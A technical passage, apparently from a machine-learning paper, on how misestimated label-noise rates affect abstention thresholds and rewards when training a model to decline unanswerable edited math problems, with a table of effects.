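Both methods assume class-conditional noise, an assumption that could fail badly for edited mathematics problems. If the editing procedure leaves wrong "decline" labels mainly on hard problems, the clearest questions will have unusually few errors. The estimated error rate might then be 1% when the true average is 12%. Auditing a random sample of "decline" labels avoids this problem.

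A wrong estimate does different harm in different methods. In noise-corrected GRPO it only makes the updates too large or too small, provided that the estimated rates add up to less than 1. With answerability labels, it shifts the point at which the model abstains. The table assumes that the true α is 0.1, β is zero and the intended threshold is 0.5:

| Assumed α | Effective threshold with forward correction | Average reward for refusing an answerable question |
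|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.44 | +0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | −0.29 |

Assuming twice the true rate moves the threshold as far as making no correction does, but towards under-abstention. This could easily happen with SUM, because the 13% from its quality check is an upper limit on the share of wrong "decline" labels. If only half of the faulty edits are still answerable, α in the half-edited mixture is 6.1% instead of 11.6%. With a penalty based on the higher figure, the model would lose 0.06 on average each time it refused an answerable question. A developer who prefers some needless refusals to more made-up answers should therefore choose an estimate from the low end of the plausible range.
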